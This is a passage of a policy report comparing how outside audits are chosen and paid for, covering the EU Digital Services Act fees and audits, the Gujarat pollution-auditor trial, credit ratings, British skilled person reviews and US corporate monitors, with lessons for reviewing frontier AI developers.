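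## The Digital Services Act: annual audits at the platform's expense and a capped fee

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) already requires "very large" online platforms and search engines to pay for their own outside audits every year. It also charges them a fee for the European Commission's supervision. A service counts as very large if it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, or about a tenth of the population.

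The DSA's audit and fee rules will soon apply to a frontier developer, OpenAI. On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, making it the first AI chatbot to be designated, as Hajdari (2026) reports in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*. According to the law firm Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*, there are now 28 designated services, and the newest must comply by January 2027. OpenAI's DSA audits will cover duties such as assessing the service's risks to elections, public health and children, but they will not cover models that OpenAI has yet to release.

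| Question | The yearly audit | The supervisory fee |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the reviewer? | The platform | Nobody, since the fee pays for the Commission's own work |
| Who pays? | The platform | All designated platforms that make a profit |
| What does the payment cover? | Whatever the contract includes; the platform also supplies access, staff time and test environments | The Commission's staff, experts and test tools |
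| Who can dispute the amount? | The platform and the auditor, under their contract | The platform, which can comment on a draft bill and then sue |

### Limits on the auditor's ties to the platform

Article 37 of the Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires the auditor to be independent and sets three specific limits:

- The auditor's fee may not depend on the result.
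- The auditor may not sell the platform other services related to the matters audited for 12 months before the audit or 12 months after it.
- The same auditor may not serve a platform for more than 10 consecutive years.

Of these limits, Illinois has only the ban on contingent fees.

The waiting period has a large gap because it doesn't cover services unrelated to the DSA. A firm can advise a platform on tax, or audit its accounts, and still qualify. The 10-year limit also leaves auditors with years of repeat business to protect. An auditor that earns a profit of €500,000 a year from a platform has up to €4.5 million in future profit at stake when it signs its first report.

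### What the platform must supply

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out how auditors must work. A platform must give its auditor access to data, staff, premises, computer systems and testing environments, and make "all necessary resources" available for tests. For example, its engineers might run a test environment while the auditor watches. The platform therefore pays for tests on its own systems, whereas the Illinois law leaves that cost to the contract. An auditor that builds its own environment must still recover the cost through its fee.

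The auditor must reach a "reasonable level of assurance", which means high but not absolute confidence in its conclusions. It bases its criteria on benchmarks that the platform provides, much as an Illinois auditor will use the developer's own framework. It must always test the platform's internal controls, but it has to test how the platform meets a particular obligation only if it has reasonable doubts or considers a test necessary. Since doubts create extra work, an auditor on a fixed fee has a reason not to look for them.

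The platform and the auditor must sign a written agreement that includes a timetable and a procedure for settling disputes, and the auditor must attach this agreement to the report. The regulation does not require the agreement to state the fee, and the public version of the report can omit confidential information. The fee may therefore not appear in the published report, even if the timetable does.

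### Who carried out the audits

In late 2024, the first 19 services published audits covering 178 obligations, according to Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes*. Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments* reports that three global accounting and consulting firms, EY, KPMG and Deloitte, did almost all the work. Many of them already had business relationships with the platforms. The only smaller firms were FTI Consulting, which audited X, and Holistic AI, which audited Wikipedia. The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025), from a research project at the University of Amsterdam, reports that EY audited five of the eight social media platforms in the first round.

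The size of the job favors large firms, because a small one would have to hire many people for a contract it might lose a year later. The regulation allows a platform to hire several auditors and an auditor to subcontract, which is meant to help specialists take part. Each must meet the independence rules separately, but they can combine their expertise.

Of the 19 services that had published two rounds of audit reports by December 2025, only AliExpress and X had changed auditors, according to the DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). X's first auditor, FTI, had written a relatively critical report. Other auditors could see that a critical firm had lost its client, although the timing doesn't prove that X replaced FTI because of its findings.

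### What the auditors would not decide

An auditor that can't reach reasonable assurance must explain why and give no conclusion on the matter. In the DSA audits, the main reason has been that the Commission was already investigating the same subject. FTI issued negative opinions on such subjects anyway. According to the DSA Observatory, this broke with a norm that EY, Deloitte and KPMG were trying to establish through an industry coalition. KPMG's *2024 DSA Audit Reports Benchmark* (2026) reports that Commission investigations still limited overall conclusions in the second round of audits.

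The auditors' caution is understandable. The Commission may contradict a favourable opinion a few months later, while reporting a breach gives it evidence against the auditor's own client, which could face a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. But the public often most needs an independent opinion on the subjects under investigation, and the rules let an auditor charge the full fee for a report that gives no opinion on those subjects.

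These gaps make the results harder to interpret. KPMG, itself a DSA auditor, found that positive conclusions rose from 72% in the first round to 79% in the second, while negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. It calls the trend a steady improvement. Together with "positive with comments", the shares add up to 100% in both years, so they appear to leave out obligations on which the auditor reached no conclusion. If those were the obligations where compliance was most doubtful, the figures would make the platforms look more compliant than they were.

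The overall opinions look much worse because a single negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative. A platform that fails one obligation gets the same result as one that fails 50. In the second round, KPMG counted 19 negative opinions, one positive and one positive with comments.

Independent researchers have also questioned the quality of the audits. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) examined 19 audit reports and found significant problems in how auditors verified the platforms' transparency practices. The DSA Observatory describes hundreds of pages of largely repetitive text.

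### How the Commission calculates its fee

Article 43 makes the platforms pay the European Commission's costs of supervising them, and none of this money goes to the auditors. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1127* (2023) sets out how the fee is calculated, starting with an estimate of the next year's costs. The estimate can include staff, outside experts and software for testing the platforms.

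The Commission then gives each service a coefficient, U, based on its monthly users in the EU. A service with 45 million to 54.9 million users has a coefficient of 1, and each further 10 million users adds 0.2. A second coefficient, T, is the fraction of the year for which the service was on the list. If the total cost is C, a service's initial share is:

C × (U × T) ÷ (the sum of U × T for all services)

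The Commission then caps each provider's fee at 0.05% of its corporate group's worldwide profit in the previous financial year. It charges any shortfall to the providers still below their caps, again in proportion to U × T. If this pushes another provider up to its cap, the Commission repeats the step.

Companies must submit their accounts by August 31. If one doesn't, the Commission presumes that the cap does not reduce its fee, so a company cannot lower its fee by hiding a profit. Each company receives a provisional bill by September 30 and has two weeks to comment. The Commission issues its final decision by November 30, and payment is due by December 31.

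The Commission's cost estimate was too low for 2024 and too high for 2025. Euronews (2025) reported that the fees collected in 2023 did not cover all of its 2024 costs. In 2024, the Commission charged €58.2 million for its work in 2025 but spent only €42.6 million, partly because it hired staff later than planned. The surplus of €15.7 million will reduce the estimate for 2027 (European Commission, *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council*, 2026), whereas Illinois carries forward only deficits.

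### How a loss-making platform pays nothing

Suppose the Commission needs €30 million from four platforms, each run by a different company and on the list all year. Their coefficients add up to 6, so each unit of coefficient costs €5 million.

| Platform | EU users | Group profit | U | Initial share | Cap | Final fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 million | €60 billion | 2 | €10 million | €30 million | €18 million |
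| B | 100 million | None (a loss) | 2 | €10 million | €0 | €0 |
| C | 50 million | €40 billion | 1 | €5 million | €20 million | €9 million |
| D | 50 million | €6 billion | 1 | €5 million | €3 million | €3 million |

B owes nothing because the fee is capped at 0.05% of profit and B made no profit. The cap also lowers D's fee by €2 million. A and C must cover the resulting €12 million shortfall. Their coefficients add up to 3, so they pay another €4 million per unit, which raises each of their fees to 80% above the initial share. A pays €18 million, although it has the same number of users as B. Even if B earned a profit of €1 billion the next year, its fee could not exceed €500,000.

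Meta has objected that companies with huge user bases pay no DSA fee if they report a loss, which leaves profitable ones with a disproportionate share, according to PYMNTS's *EU Court Tells Commission to Redraft Digital Services Act Fee Rules* (2025). ChatGPT could become a prominent example. It declared 159.1 million monthly EU users, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). That would give it a coefficient of 3.2 if the steps of 0.2 continue, but OpenAI would owe no fee in 2027 if its group reported a loss for 2026.

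The cap has a reasonable purpose, since a large audience does not always bring in money. Wikipedia has enough users to be on the list, but a nonprofit runs it.

### Meta's and TikTok's court cases

Meta and TikTok challenged their first fees, for 2023, in the EU's General Court (cases T-55/24 and T-58/24). Both won on September 10, 2025, but on a narrow point about how the Commission had made its rules.

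To divide the bill, the Commission had to compare the platforms' user numbers. Platforms count their users in different ways, and some kept their methods confidential. The Commission therefore used one method for all platforms, with data from two outside companies, Sensor Tower and Similarweb. It attached a description of the method to each company's bill. TikTok argued that the Commission should have used the figures that platforms report themselves.

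In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), the General Court accepted that the Commission could use a common method and outside data to count users. But it held that the count was an "essential and indispensable element" of the fee, so the method should have been set out in a delegated act. The Commission must consult experts from the member states before adopting such an act, and the European Parliament and the Council can object to it. The Commission had avoided that scrutiny by putting the method in an annex to individual decisions.

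The court annulled the 2023 fee decisions for Meta and TikTok. It did not decide whether the cap or the redistribution of shortfalls was lawful. It also left open whether the outside data were a fair measure (Tar and Newman, 2025, *Meta, TikTok win on DSA fees; EU judges leave methodology dispute unresolved*).

Neither company got an immediate refund. The court found no error in the duty to pay and worried that refunds would leave the Commission without money for supervision, so it kept the decisions in effect until the Commission corrected the method, for at most 12 months after the judgments became final.

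The Commission appealed both judgments to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, so they did not become final and the 12-month period did not begin. It filed the Meta appeal on November 20, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment concerning Digital Services Act*. By the end of March 2026, the Commission listed 11 pending cases, including the two appeals and new challenges to later fees from Google, Amazon, Zalando and Stripchat. MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026) reports that the new cases dispute the user figures and the use of group-wide profits, so the courts may still have to rule on the formula itself.

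### Adapting the formula to AI developers

A cap based on profit would suit an AI levy badly, because a frontier developer can spend billions of dollars on chips and research, report a loss and pay nothing. The formula also works only if other companies make enough profit to cover the shortfall. With fees capped at 0.05% of profit, the €58.2 million that the Commission charged in 2024 required combined profits of at least €116 billion. The designated platforms include some of the world's most profitable companies, but a state that charges only a handful of AI developers might find most of them at their caps and be unable to recover the rest of its costs.

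Legislators could base the cap on spending instead of profit, so that a loss would no longer reduce the fee to zero. A cap of 0.05% of AI research and development spending would be $50,000 for a company that spends $100 million and $5 million for one that spends $10 billion. The law should also specify who pays if every developer reaches its cap, which the DSA regulation does not do.

User numbers are a poor basis for dividing the cost of AI supervision, because a developer might use its most dangerous model only inside the company. That model would have no public users but would still need close supervision. The number of frontier models a company trains, or the compute it uses to train them, would better indicate how much work the regulator has to do.

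Before sending the first bill, officials also need to decide how to measure each company's size. American administrative law differs from the EU's, but a developer that learned the method only when it was billed could make a complaint much like TikTok's. New York's office could avoid this by defining the levy's "pro rata" shares and data sources in a formal rule, after public comment.

An AI levy should remain payable while a company challenges it. Despite the lawsuits, every DSA provider paid its 2025 fee on time, and the Commission could keep working with the €54.8 million it collected. Prompt payment is easy when the fee cannot exceed 0.05% of profit, so a small developer that owes a larger share of its profit might need to pay in installments.

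## The Gujarat audit experiment: paying auditors from a central pool

The Illinois law, the FRONTIER Act and the DSA all let a company choose and pay its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested an alternative on factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. About half of the factories kept hiring their own pollution auditors. The others had to accept an auditor picked at random, whose fee came from a central pool. Over two years, the randomly assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met a legal limit, and the factories they audited polluted less.

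### How factories hired their auditors

In 1995, farmers sued Gujarat's government for letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from a research funder that supported the trial. In response, the state's High Court required yearly outside audits of the factories most likely to pollute. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the factory and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator.

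The factory hired and paid the auditor, and Duflo and colleagues explain how this could corrupt the findings. A factory could shop for a favorable report and pay only if it got one, so auditors gained business by being known as lenient. If both sides had agreed on the result in advance, the arrangement also rewarded auditors who skipped the measurements, because they could charge the least.

Prices suggest that this happened often. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the trial, cost about 40,000 rupees, or $800 at the time. Factories reported paying 24,000 rupees on average, and some auditors and factories said a report could cost as little as 10,000. California's SB 813 allows IVOs to charge "reasonable market rates", but in Gujarat the market rate was too low to cover a proper audit.

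Gujarat already had several safeguards. A firm could audit the same factory for no more than three years in a row, compared with ten under the DSA. The board recertified audit teams every two years and could bar auditors who filed false reports, much as the FRONTIER Act would let the government revoke an IVO's licence. These safeguards did little good because almost nobody checked the auditors' readings. The board considered the reports too unreliable to use for enforcement and gave them only a cursory review.

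### The design of the trial

The trial covered all 473 eligible factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them in a treatment group and left the other 240, the control group, under the old system. They made four changes for the treatment group:

1. They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
2. They paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover an average audit and a small profit.
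3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They came unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

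Auditors earned the accuracy bonus by matching the second measurement, whether or not the factory passed, so it differed from the contingent fees that Illinois bans.

More auditors volunteered than the researchers needed. Some firms, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year, worked in both groups at once, so the researchers could compare the same firm's reports under the two systems. Late in that year, they had the colleges repeat readings at a sample of control factories. About six months after the last audits, they measured pollution at factories in both groups.

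### What the auditors reported and what the factories did

The first two rows of the table cover particles in boiler smoke, for which the legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic meter. The third covers all the air and water pollutants that the researchers analyzed.

| Measure | Control group | Treatment group |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' smoke readings just below the limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
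| Repeat smoke readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of auditors' passing readings over repeat passing readings, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Average fee per audit | 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |

In the control group, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the smoke limit, while the repeat readings showed that 59% did. Auditors who invented a number usually chose one just under the limit, presumably because a very clean result might have looked suspicious. The reforms greatly reduced this practice but didn't end it.

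Pollution at the treatment factories fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the control group. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network that ran the trial, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance.

The dirtiest factories made nearly all the cuts in pollution, so the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The board rarely closed a factory or cut off its power for slightly exceeding a limit, but when a reading was more than ten times the limit, it ordered or threatened one of these penalties over 70% of the time. Honest reports therefore mattered most to factories that expected the board to act on them. An honest AI audit would probably also have little effect on a developer that expected no penalty.

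Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reforms cost society about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits of $7,300, mainly from lower pollution. They warn that these figures depend on strong assumptions.

Several AI laws and bills have adopted the old audit system, which a blogger writing as gulzar05 (2015) called a "straw-man" because some Indian states already assigned auditors randomly for small public works such as school buildings. The blogger also objected that the trial's result was obvious, but the trial measured how large the bias was, which no one could have worked out from common sense alone.

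### Which of the changes mattered

The researchers introduced the reforms as a package, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. 473 factories were too few to test the reforms separately, though some of the other evidence helps distinguish their effects.

Audit firms that worked in both groups reported more pollution at treatment factories than at control factories. The reforms are therefore unlikely to have succeeded only by attracting more honest audit firms. The result also counts against the idea that auditors become honest simply because they earn more, since extra income would have affected a firm's work in both groups.

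The higher fee probably did little by itself. It was 21,000 rupees above the average fee in the control group, but Duflo and colleagues estimate that taking the measurements properly cost an extra 26,000. An auditor who had previously invented the numbers could therefore earn less than before by doing honest work. Without checks, such an auditor could have kept the extra money or shared it with the factory.

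The evidence for the accuracy bonus is better. When it began, the pollution that auditors reported in the treatment group jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control group, after falling throughout the first year. The timing is consistent with the bonus causing the jump, but the researchers did not randomize the bonus, so something else could have caused it.

The repeat readings may also have improved reporting on their own. After the colleges began visiting control factories, audit firms whose clients had recently been visited reported more accurately at other control factories. The researchers think these firms realized that someone might check their work there too, but they call this evidence tentative.

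The researchers offer only a theoretical argument for random assignment and the central pool. If a pool pays but the factory still chooses the auditor, the auditor still wants a reputation for leniency. Random assignment without a set fee may leave the auditor with too little money to do the work. Even with random assignment and a set fee, a factory can offer a bribe, which is safer to accept if nobody repeats the readings. A legislature that created a pool for AI reviews but let developers pick the reviewers would be adopting a design that this trial did not test.

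The researchers raised the money for the pool themselves, so the trial can't show how companies would react to a levy or whether they would try to influence whoever managed the fund.

### What Gujarat and the rest of India adopted

The board's leaders approved the reforms in 2012, but the reforms also needed the High Court's permission, which came in January 2015. Software now assigns the auditors at random. According to J-PAL, factories pay a fixed fee for each audit.

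| Question | Old system | Trial | Since 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the reviewer? | The factory | The researchers, at random | The board's software, at random |
| Who pays? | The factory | A pool that the researchers funded | The factory |
| What does the payment cover? | Whatever the two sides agree, often less than a full audit | Travel, sampling, laboratory work and a small profit | The audit, at a fixed fee |
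| Who can dispute the amount? | The factory and the auditor, by bargaining | Neither side can bargain | Neither side can bargain |

3ie reports that the board had still not introduced on-site repeat readings by 2019. A former official told 3ie that the board had first taken up only the "practicable" suggestions. 3ie suspects that a shortage of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, may explain the delay. Gujarat thus adopted random assignment and a fixed fee but left out the checks, the only one of the three measures for which the trial has some separate evidence.

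Neither 3ie nor J-PAL reports a test of whether the statewide version works as well as the trial did. India's national auditor, the CAG, later found that the High Court's orders on the audits "were not being followed prudently". In every case it checked, for example, auditors had measured noise only in the daytime.

Pollution boards in two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered versions of the scheme but kept letting factories certify themselves. The boards had no existing supply of auditors, and a company could have challenged the change in court.

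India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national audit rules that require random assignment. The rules leave fees to later guidelines, and one clause refers to audits that the company assigns, which could weaken the requirement. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*, a commentary on the rules, calls for pooled payment as well.

### Credit ratings: what changed when issuers began to pay

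Credit rating agencies grade how likely a bond's issuer, such as a company, is to repay its debt. The agencies once charged investors for the grades. Later they began charging issuers, who want high grades because these let them borrow more cheaply.

*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P switched from charging investors to charging issuers in 1974. Moody's had switched four years earlier. While S&P still charged investors, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After it began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase occurred only where the conflict of interest was greatest, on bonds expected to bring in higher fees or issued by weaker borrowers.

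This evidence isolates the effect of payment better than the Gujarat trial does, because S&P changed who paid without also introducing random assignment of auditors or repeat measurements. But nobody randomized the switch, and a higher rating isn't necessarily less accurate. S&P might have been too harsh before 1974, although that would not easily explain why only some bonds got higher ratings. A study by Strobl and Xia, which Duflo and colleagues cite, supports the same conclusion. It compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies and found a larger gap when the agency that charged issuers had more business at stake.

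*Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020), from the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, argues that charging issuers for ratings gives investors a stronger and less biased signal than charging investors or relying on government-sponsored ratings. It finds that even among the mortgage-backed securities at the center of the 2008 crisis, those with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years.

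That finding shows the agencies put the securities in roughly the right order, but they could still have rated all of them too highly. Suppose investors expect 1% of top-rated bonds and 5% of the next grade to default, and the actual figures are 10% and 30%. The order is correct, but anyone who relied on the top grade took ten times the expected risk. For an AI review, the level of risk matters more than the order, because a reviewer could correctly identify the safer of two models and still be wrong to approve it.

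### Applying the design to AI reviews

Gujarat had hundreds of factories and dozens of audit firms, while only a handful of companies train frontier models and few organizations can review them. Under random assignment, a reviewer still could not lose next year's contract for writing a critical report. But suppose three reviewers are qualified to assess a developer, one sells the developer consulting services, and another recently hired the developer's safety staff. Once officials exclude those two, only one reviewer remains and the assignment cannot be random.

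A small market could have one advantage. Duflo and colleagues note that auditors in concentrated markets may have more reason to protect their reputations, even when clients choose them. But they add that recent American experience suggests concern for reputation isn't a reliable safeguard without a regulator.

AI reviewers also need more time to learn how a company works than an auditor who spends three days a year at a textile plant. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for several years when a company takes a long time to understand. If learning a developer's systems costs $300,000, appointing a new reviewer every year adds $300,000 to each annual review, while a three-year assignment adds an average of $100,000 a year. A longer assignment gives the reviewer and the developer more time to become friendly, but the reviewer still can't earn a renewal by being lenient.

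#### Checking reviewers without a settled measure of truth

The engineering colleges could judge an auditor's work because they measured the same smoke with the same kind of equipment. Many findings in AI reviews have no equivalent check, since two honest teams can reach different conclusions about a model because one gave it more tokens or used better agent software. If a law required a bonus for agreeing with a second reviewer, the first might try to guess what the second would conclude.

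A second team can check some findings definitively, such as whether an executive approved a model before its release or whether a particular test produces the reported score under the same token limit. An accuracy bonus could be limited to such findings. Opinions on whether a safety framework is adequate would need a different safeguard, such as the second verifier that ARI proposes.

Regulators could also test reviewers by planting faults. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by Rahman (2012) in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. In an AI review, officials could work with the developer to remove an approval record or supply a test model with a known dangerous ability. A reviewer that missed the fault would find it hard to explain the miss as a difference of opinion. Planted faults would be a poor test of whether a reviewer can find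 dangers nobody has thought of.

#### The cost of repeating the work

In the illustrative yearly bill of $1.84 million for one developer, agent tests cost $360,000 and the reviewer's staff cost $900,000. Having a second team repeat a fifth of this work would cost about $252,000, or 14% of the bill, if that team could use the same evaluation environment. A large developer could afford this, but it would take scarce specialists away from other reviews.

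The second team also needs the same model and records, but the developer may already have deactivated the model, as METR found at OpenAI. A law that relied on repeat work would have to make developers keep models and logs until the second team had finished.

Repeating some findings from every AI review would work better than repeating a sample of whole reviews. An auditor in Gujarat took many readings a year and could expect the colleges to repeat some of them. If officials repeated one in five AI reviews, a reviewer with a single client would wait five years on average for a check. If they instead repeated a fifth of the findings in every review, a reviewer that falsified ten findings would have an 89% chance of having at least one of them checked. Random checks can still miss a single crucial falsehood, so a second team should always check the most important findings.

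A trial like Gujarat's would not work on whole AI companies because there are too few of them. A regulator could instead give many individual reviewers the same records, containing known faults, and randomly vary how it pays them. It could tell some that the developer would choose next year's reviewer and others that the state would, then count how many faults each group reported. The test would leave out the pressure of a long business relationship, but it could separate the effects of payment, selection and checking, which the Gujarat trial could not.

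## Skilled person reviews and corporate monitors: what counts as a reasonable cost

The Gujarat trial could use a flat fee for every audit because the factories were similar and each audit took about three days. Reviews of banks or AI developers vary too much for that, so somebody has to judge whether each bill is reasonable. British financial regulators and American prosecutors both order outside reviews of companies and make them pay, and each has developed ways to control the cost.

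### Skilled person reviews in Britain

Section 166 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* lets the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, order a report on a firm from a "skilled person", such as an accountant, a lawyer or a technical specialist. The FCA always sets the scope and the firm always pays.

Usually the firm proposes a reviewer, the FCA approves the choice and the firm signs the contract. The FCA can also nominate a reviewer, give the firm a shortlist, or hire the reviewer itself and recover the cost from the firm. According to the FCA's *Skilled person reviews*, when the regulator hires directly, it uses a panel of approved suppliers, organized by subject. Where appropriate, it runs a tender and compares candidates' skills, resources, conflicts of interest and commercial terms. A firm that appoints its own reviewer may use the panel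 but does not have to.

The FCA's *Reports by skilled persons* (2019), a chapter of its rulebook, gives three reasons for the regulator to hire the reviewer directly: the report is urgent, the subject is sensitive, or one report will cover several firms.

Before it decides to order a report, the FCA considers whether a visit, a request for information or its own investigators would be enough. It also normally discusses the scope, the choice of reviewer and the likely cost with the firm. If it orders the report, it sets the scope and timetable in a written notice.

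The FCA has a financial reason to use a skilled person rather than its own staff. It recovers the cost of its staff from the whole industry through general fees, but the firm under review pays for a skilled person. The rulebook therefore lists circumstances that help justify charging the firm, such as when it would benefit from the work, has kept poor records, or should have done the work itself.

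The rules are looser once the work begins. The FCA expects the firm to report an initial estimate and the final cost, and it can ask the reviewer for the time spent and costs to date, but it does not have to approve a budget. If the reviewer expects to exceed its estimate, the rulebook states only that it "will no doubt wish to advise the firm".

The chapter gives the firm no way to appeal against the cost, but it makes it hard for a fee dispute to stop the report. When a firm appoints the reviewer, their contract must let the FCA enforce the reviewer's duty to deliver the report and cooperate. If the FCA does so, the reviewer can't defend itself by raising unrelated matters, which would presumably include an unpaid invoice. An unpaid reviewer would therefore still have to deliver the report, and may have to sue for its fee.

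### What the British reviews cost

The FCA commissioned 31 reviews in the 2025/26 financial year, according to its *Skilled person reports 2025/26*. The firm under review appointed the reviewer in 26 of them, and the FCA did so in five. Eleven companies carried out all the reviews. The 19 reviews completed that year cost £47.6 million, or £2.5 million on average. The average is similar in scale to the several million dollars a year that Brundage and colleagues estimate for the deepest AI audits.

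The cost of individual reviews varies widely around the average. The FCA's *Information on cost of S166s in the insurance sector in 2025/26* (2026) lists three completed reviews that cost £624,784 in total, so the other 16 must have averaged about £2.9 million. A cap set at the overall average would be more than ten times too high for some reviews and too low for others.

These figures don't show which form of appointment is cheaper. The two insurance reviews that firms contracted averaged about £183,000. The one that the FCA contracted cost about £258,000, or about £215,000 without the 20% value-added tax, which the FCA includes only for its own contracts. Three reviews are also too few for a useful comparison.

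Costs are also hard to compare over time. Insurance Times reported a bill of £2.7 million for the year to March 2024, when the FCA commissioned eight reviews of general insurance and protection firms. At that time the FCA counted the costs of all reviews in progress, but it now counts only those of completed reviews. An AI regulator that wanted to judge new bills against past prices would need to record costs the same way every year, along with each review's scope.

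#### The matching power over online platforms

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, has a similar power over online services under section 104 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*. It can appoint a skilled person itself or require the company to do so. Either way, the company must pay the reviewer's fee and expenses directly to the reviewer. If it doesn't, the reviewer can ask a court to enforce payment.

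Ofcom's *Online safety information gathering guidance* lets a company consider cost when it proposes a reviewer. Ofcom approves only candidates who have the necessary skills and no conflict of interest that might affect their opinion, so the company can't choose on price alone. The right to go to court gives reviewers more protection than a contract alone, although a small evaluator could run out of money before it won.

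### Monitors imposed by US prosecutors

A corporate monitor is an outsider, often a lawyer, who checks whether a company is keeping the promises it made to settle a criminal case. Prosecutors often agree to drop the charges if the company complies for a set period. The company pays the monitor.

*Corporate Crime* (Larence, 2009), GAO testimony to Congress, reports that 48 of the 152 deferred prosecution and non-prosecution agreements the Justice Department had negotiated since 1993 required a monitor. More than half of the 13 companies the GAO consulted raised concerns about the monitor's cost, the scope of the job or the amount of work done. The department left the company and the monitor to negotiate the fee, and companies were unsure whether the department would help settle a dispute. Some didn't know they could complain to the department, and others were reluctant to.

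The best-known dispute concerned Zimmer, a maker of artificial hips and knees. In 2007, prosecutor Christopher Christie chose the consulting firm of his old boss, former Attorney General John Ashcroft, as Zimmer's monitor. Courthouse News reported that the firm would receive $1.5 million to $2.9 million a month, including a flat fee of $750,000. Over 18 months, the total would be $27 million to $52 million. The flat fees would account for $13.5 million of that, regardless of how much work the firm did.

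Zimmer said the proposed fee had "shocked" it, according to Orthopedics This Week's *Christie and Ashcroft*. Christie replied that the monitor's team had uncovered "serious revelations" about Zimmer that needed quick resolution. Zimmer was in a weak position to bargain. Under its agreement, the charge would be dismissed if the monitor certified its compliance after 18 months, according to Fox News' *Former Attorney General John Ashcroft Testifies on Public-Private Corporate Monitoring*. An AI developer that needs a reviewer's approval to release a model would have a similar reason not to question the bill.

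#### The May 2025 policy

The US Department of Justice first changed how it selected monitors in 2008. A 2010 memo allowed it to arbitrate disagreements between a company and its monitor, according to Crowell & Moring's *White Collar*. In May 2025, Matthew Galeotti, the head of the department's Criminal Division, added direct controls on cost. Morgan Lewis' *US Department of Justice Releases New Corporate Monitor Policy* (2025) lists these controls among the policy's most notable changes.

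Galeotti (2025), in *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters*, sets out how the process now works:

1. Prosecutors decide whether a monitor's benefits outweigh the cost. They consider the risk of another crime, whether another regulator already supervises the company, and how well its own controls work.
2. The company proposes three to five candidates and names its favorite. The department can reject any of them and ask for others.
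3. The settlement caps the monitor's hourly rates.
4. The monitor submits a budget for the whole job, including staff numbers and expected hours.
5. Before each phase, the monitor submits an updated estimate, which the department must approve. The monitor can earn more than the approved amount only if it first shows that the extra work is necessary and gets written permission.
6. The company, the monitor and the department meet at least twice a year.

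The monitor's costs must be proportionate to the seriousness of the crime, the company's profits, and its present size and risk. Galeotti gives no formula for combining these factors.

These rules would have exposed a flat monthly payment like the one in Zimmer's contract before the work began. But they also give the department the power to underfund a review. Mondaq's *Think Compliance Got Easier?* reports that the department was reviewing all existing monitorships to see whether they were still necessary. The department had already ended two early at the commodities company Glencore, and Radical Compliance's *Diving Into Glencore Compliance Report* (2025) describes this as part of a larger retreat from using monitors. Officials who oppose AI reviews could likewise use budget approval to limit them. Requiring them to publish their reasons for refusing money would make this easier to detect.

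#### MoneyGram's bill

MoneyGram, a money-transfer company, accepted a monitor in a settlement over its controls against fraud and money laundering. It later agreed to extend the settlement by 30 months and forfeited $125 million, according to the US Department of Justice's *MoneyGram International Inc. Agrees to Extend Deferred Prosecution Agreement, Forfeits $125 Million*. MoneyGram (2020) reported "direct monitor costs" of $11.3 million for 2018 and $13.9 million for 2019 in its annual results.

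MoneyGram's 2019 bill for the monitor was about 1.1% of revenue, and the bills for the two years together came to a fifth of the amount forfeited. The company paid more for the monitor that year than the $8.9 million it reported for its program to improve compliance. That doesn't prove the monitor was too expensive, since it may have pushed the company to spend its compliance money better. Jaeger reports in *Monitor certifies MoneyGram's AML program after lengthy DPA* that the monitor approved the company's anti-money-laundering program and the agreement ended after eight years.

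MoneyGram lost money in both 2018 and 2019, so almost any monitor would look unaffordable if its cost were compared with the company's profits. The same would be true of many AI developers, so it is better to compare their costs with their research spending, which is also a better basis for capping a levy.

| Question | Skilled person reviews | US monitors under the 2025 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the reviewer? | The firm, with the FCA's approval, or the FCA | The department, from the company's candidates |
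| Who pays? | The firm | The company |
| What does the payment cover? | Work within the scope that the FCA sets | Work within the budget that the department approves |
| Who can dispute the amount? | The firm, under its contract; the FCA's rules include no appeal | The company can raise it with the department, which controls the budget |

### Six tests of a reasonable cost

The British and American rules suggest six tests for an AI review, although neither system applies all of them in full.

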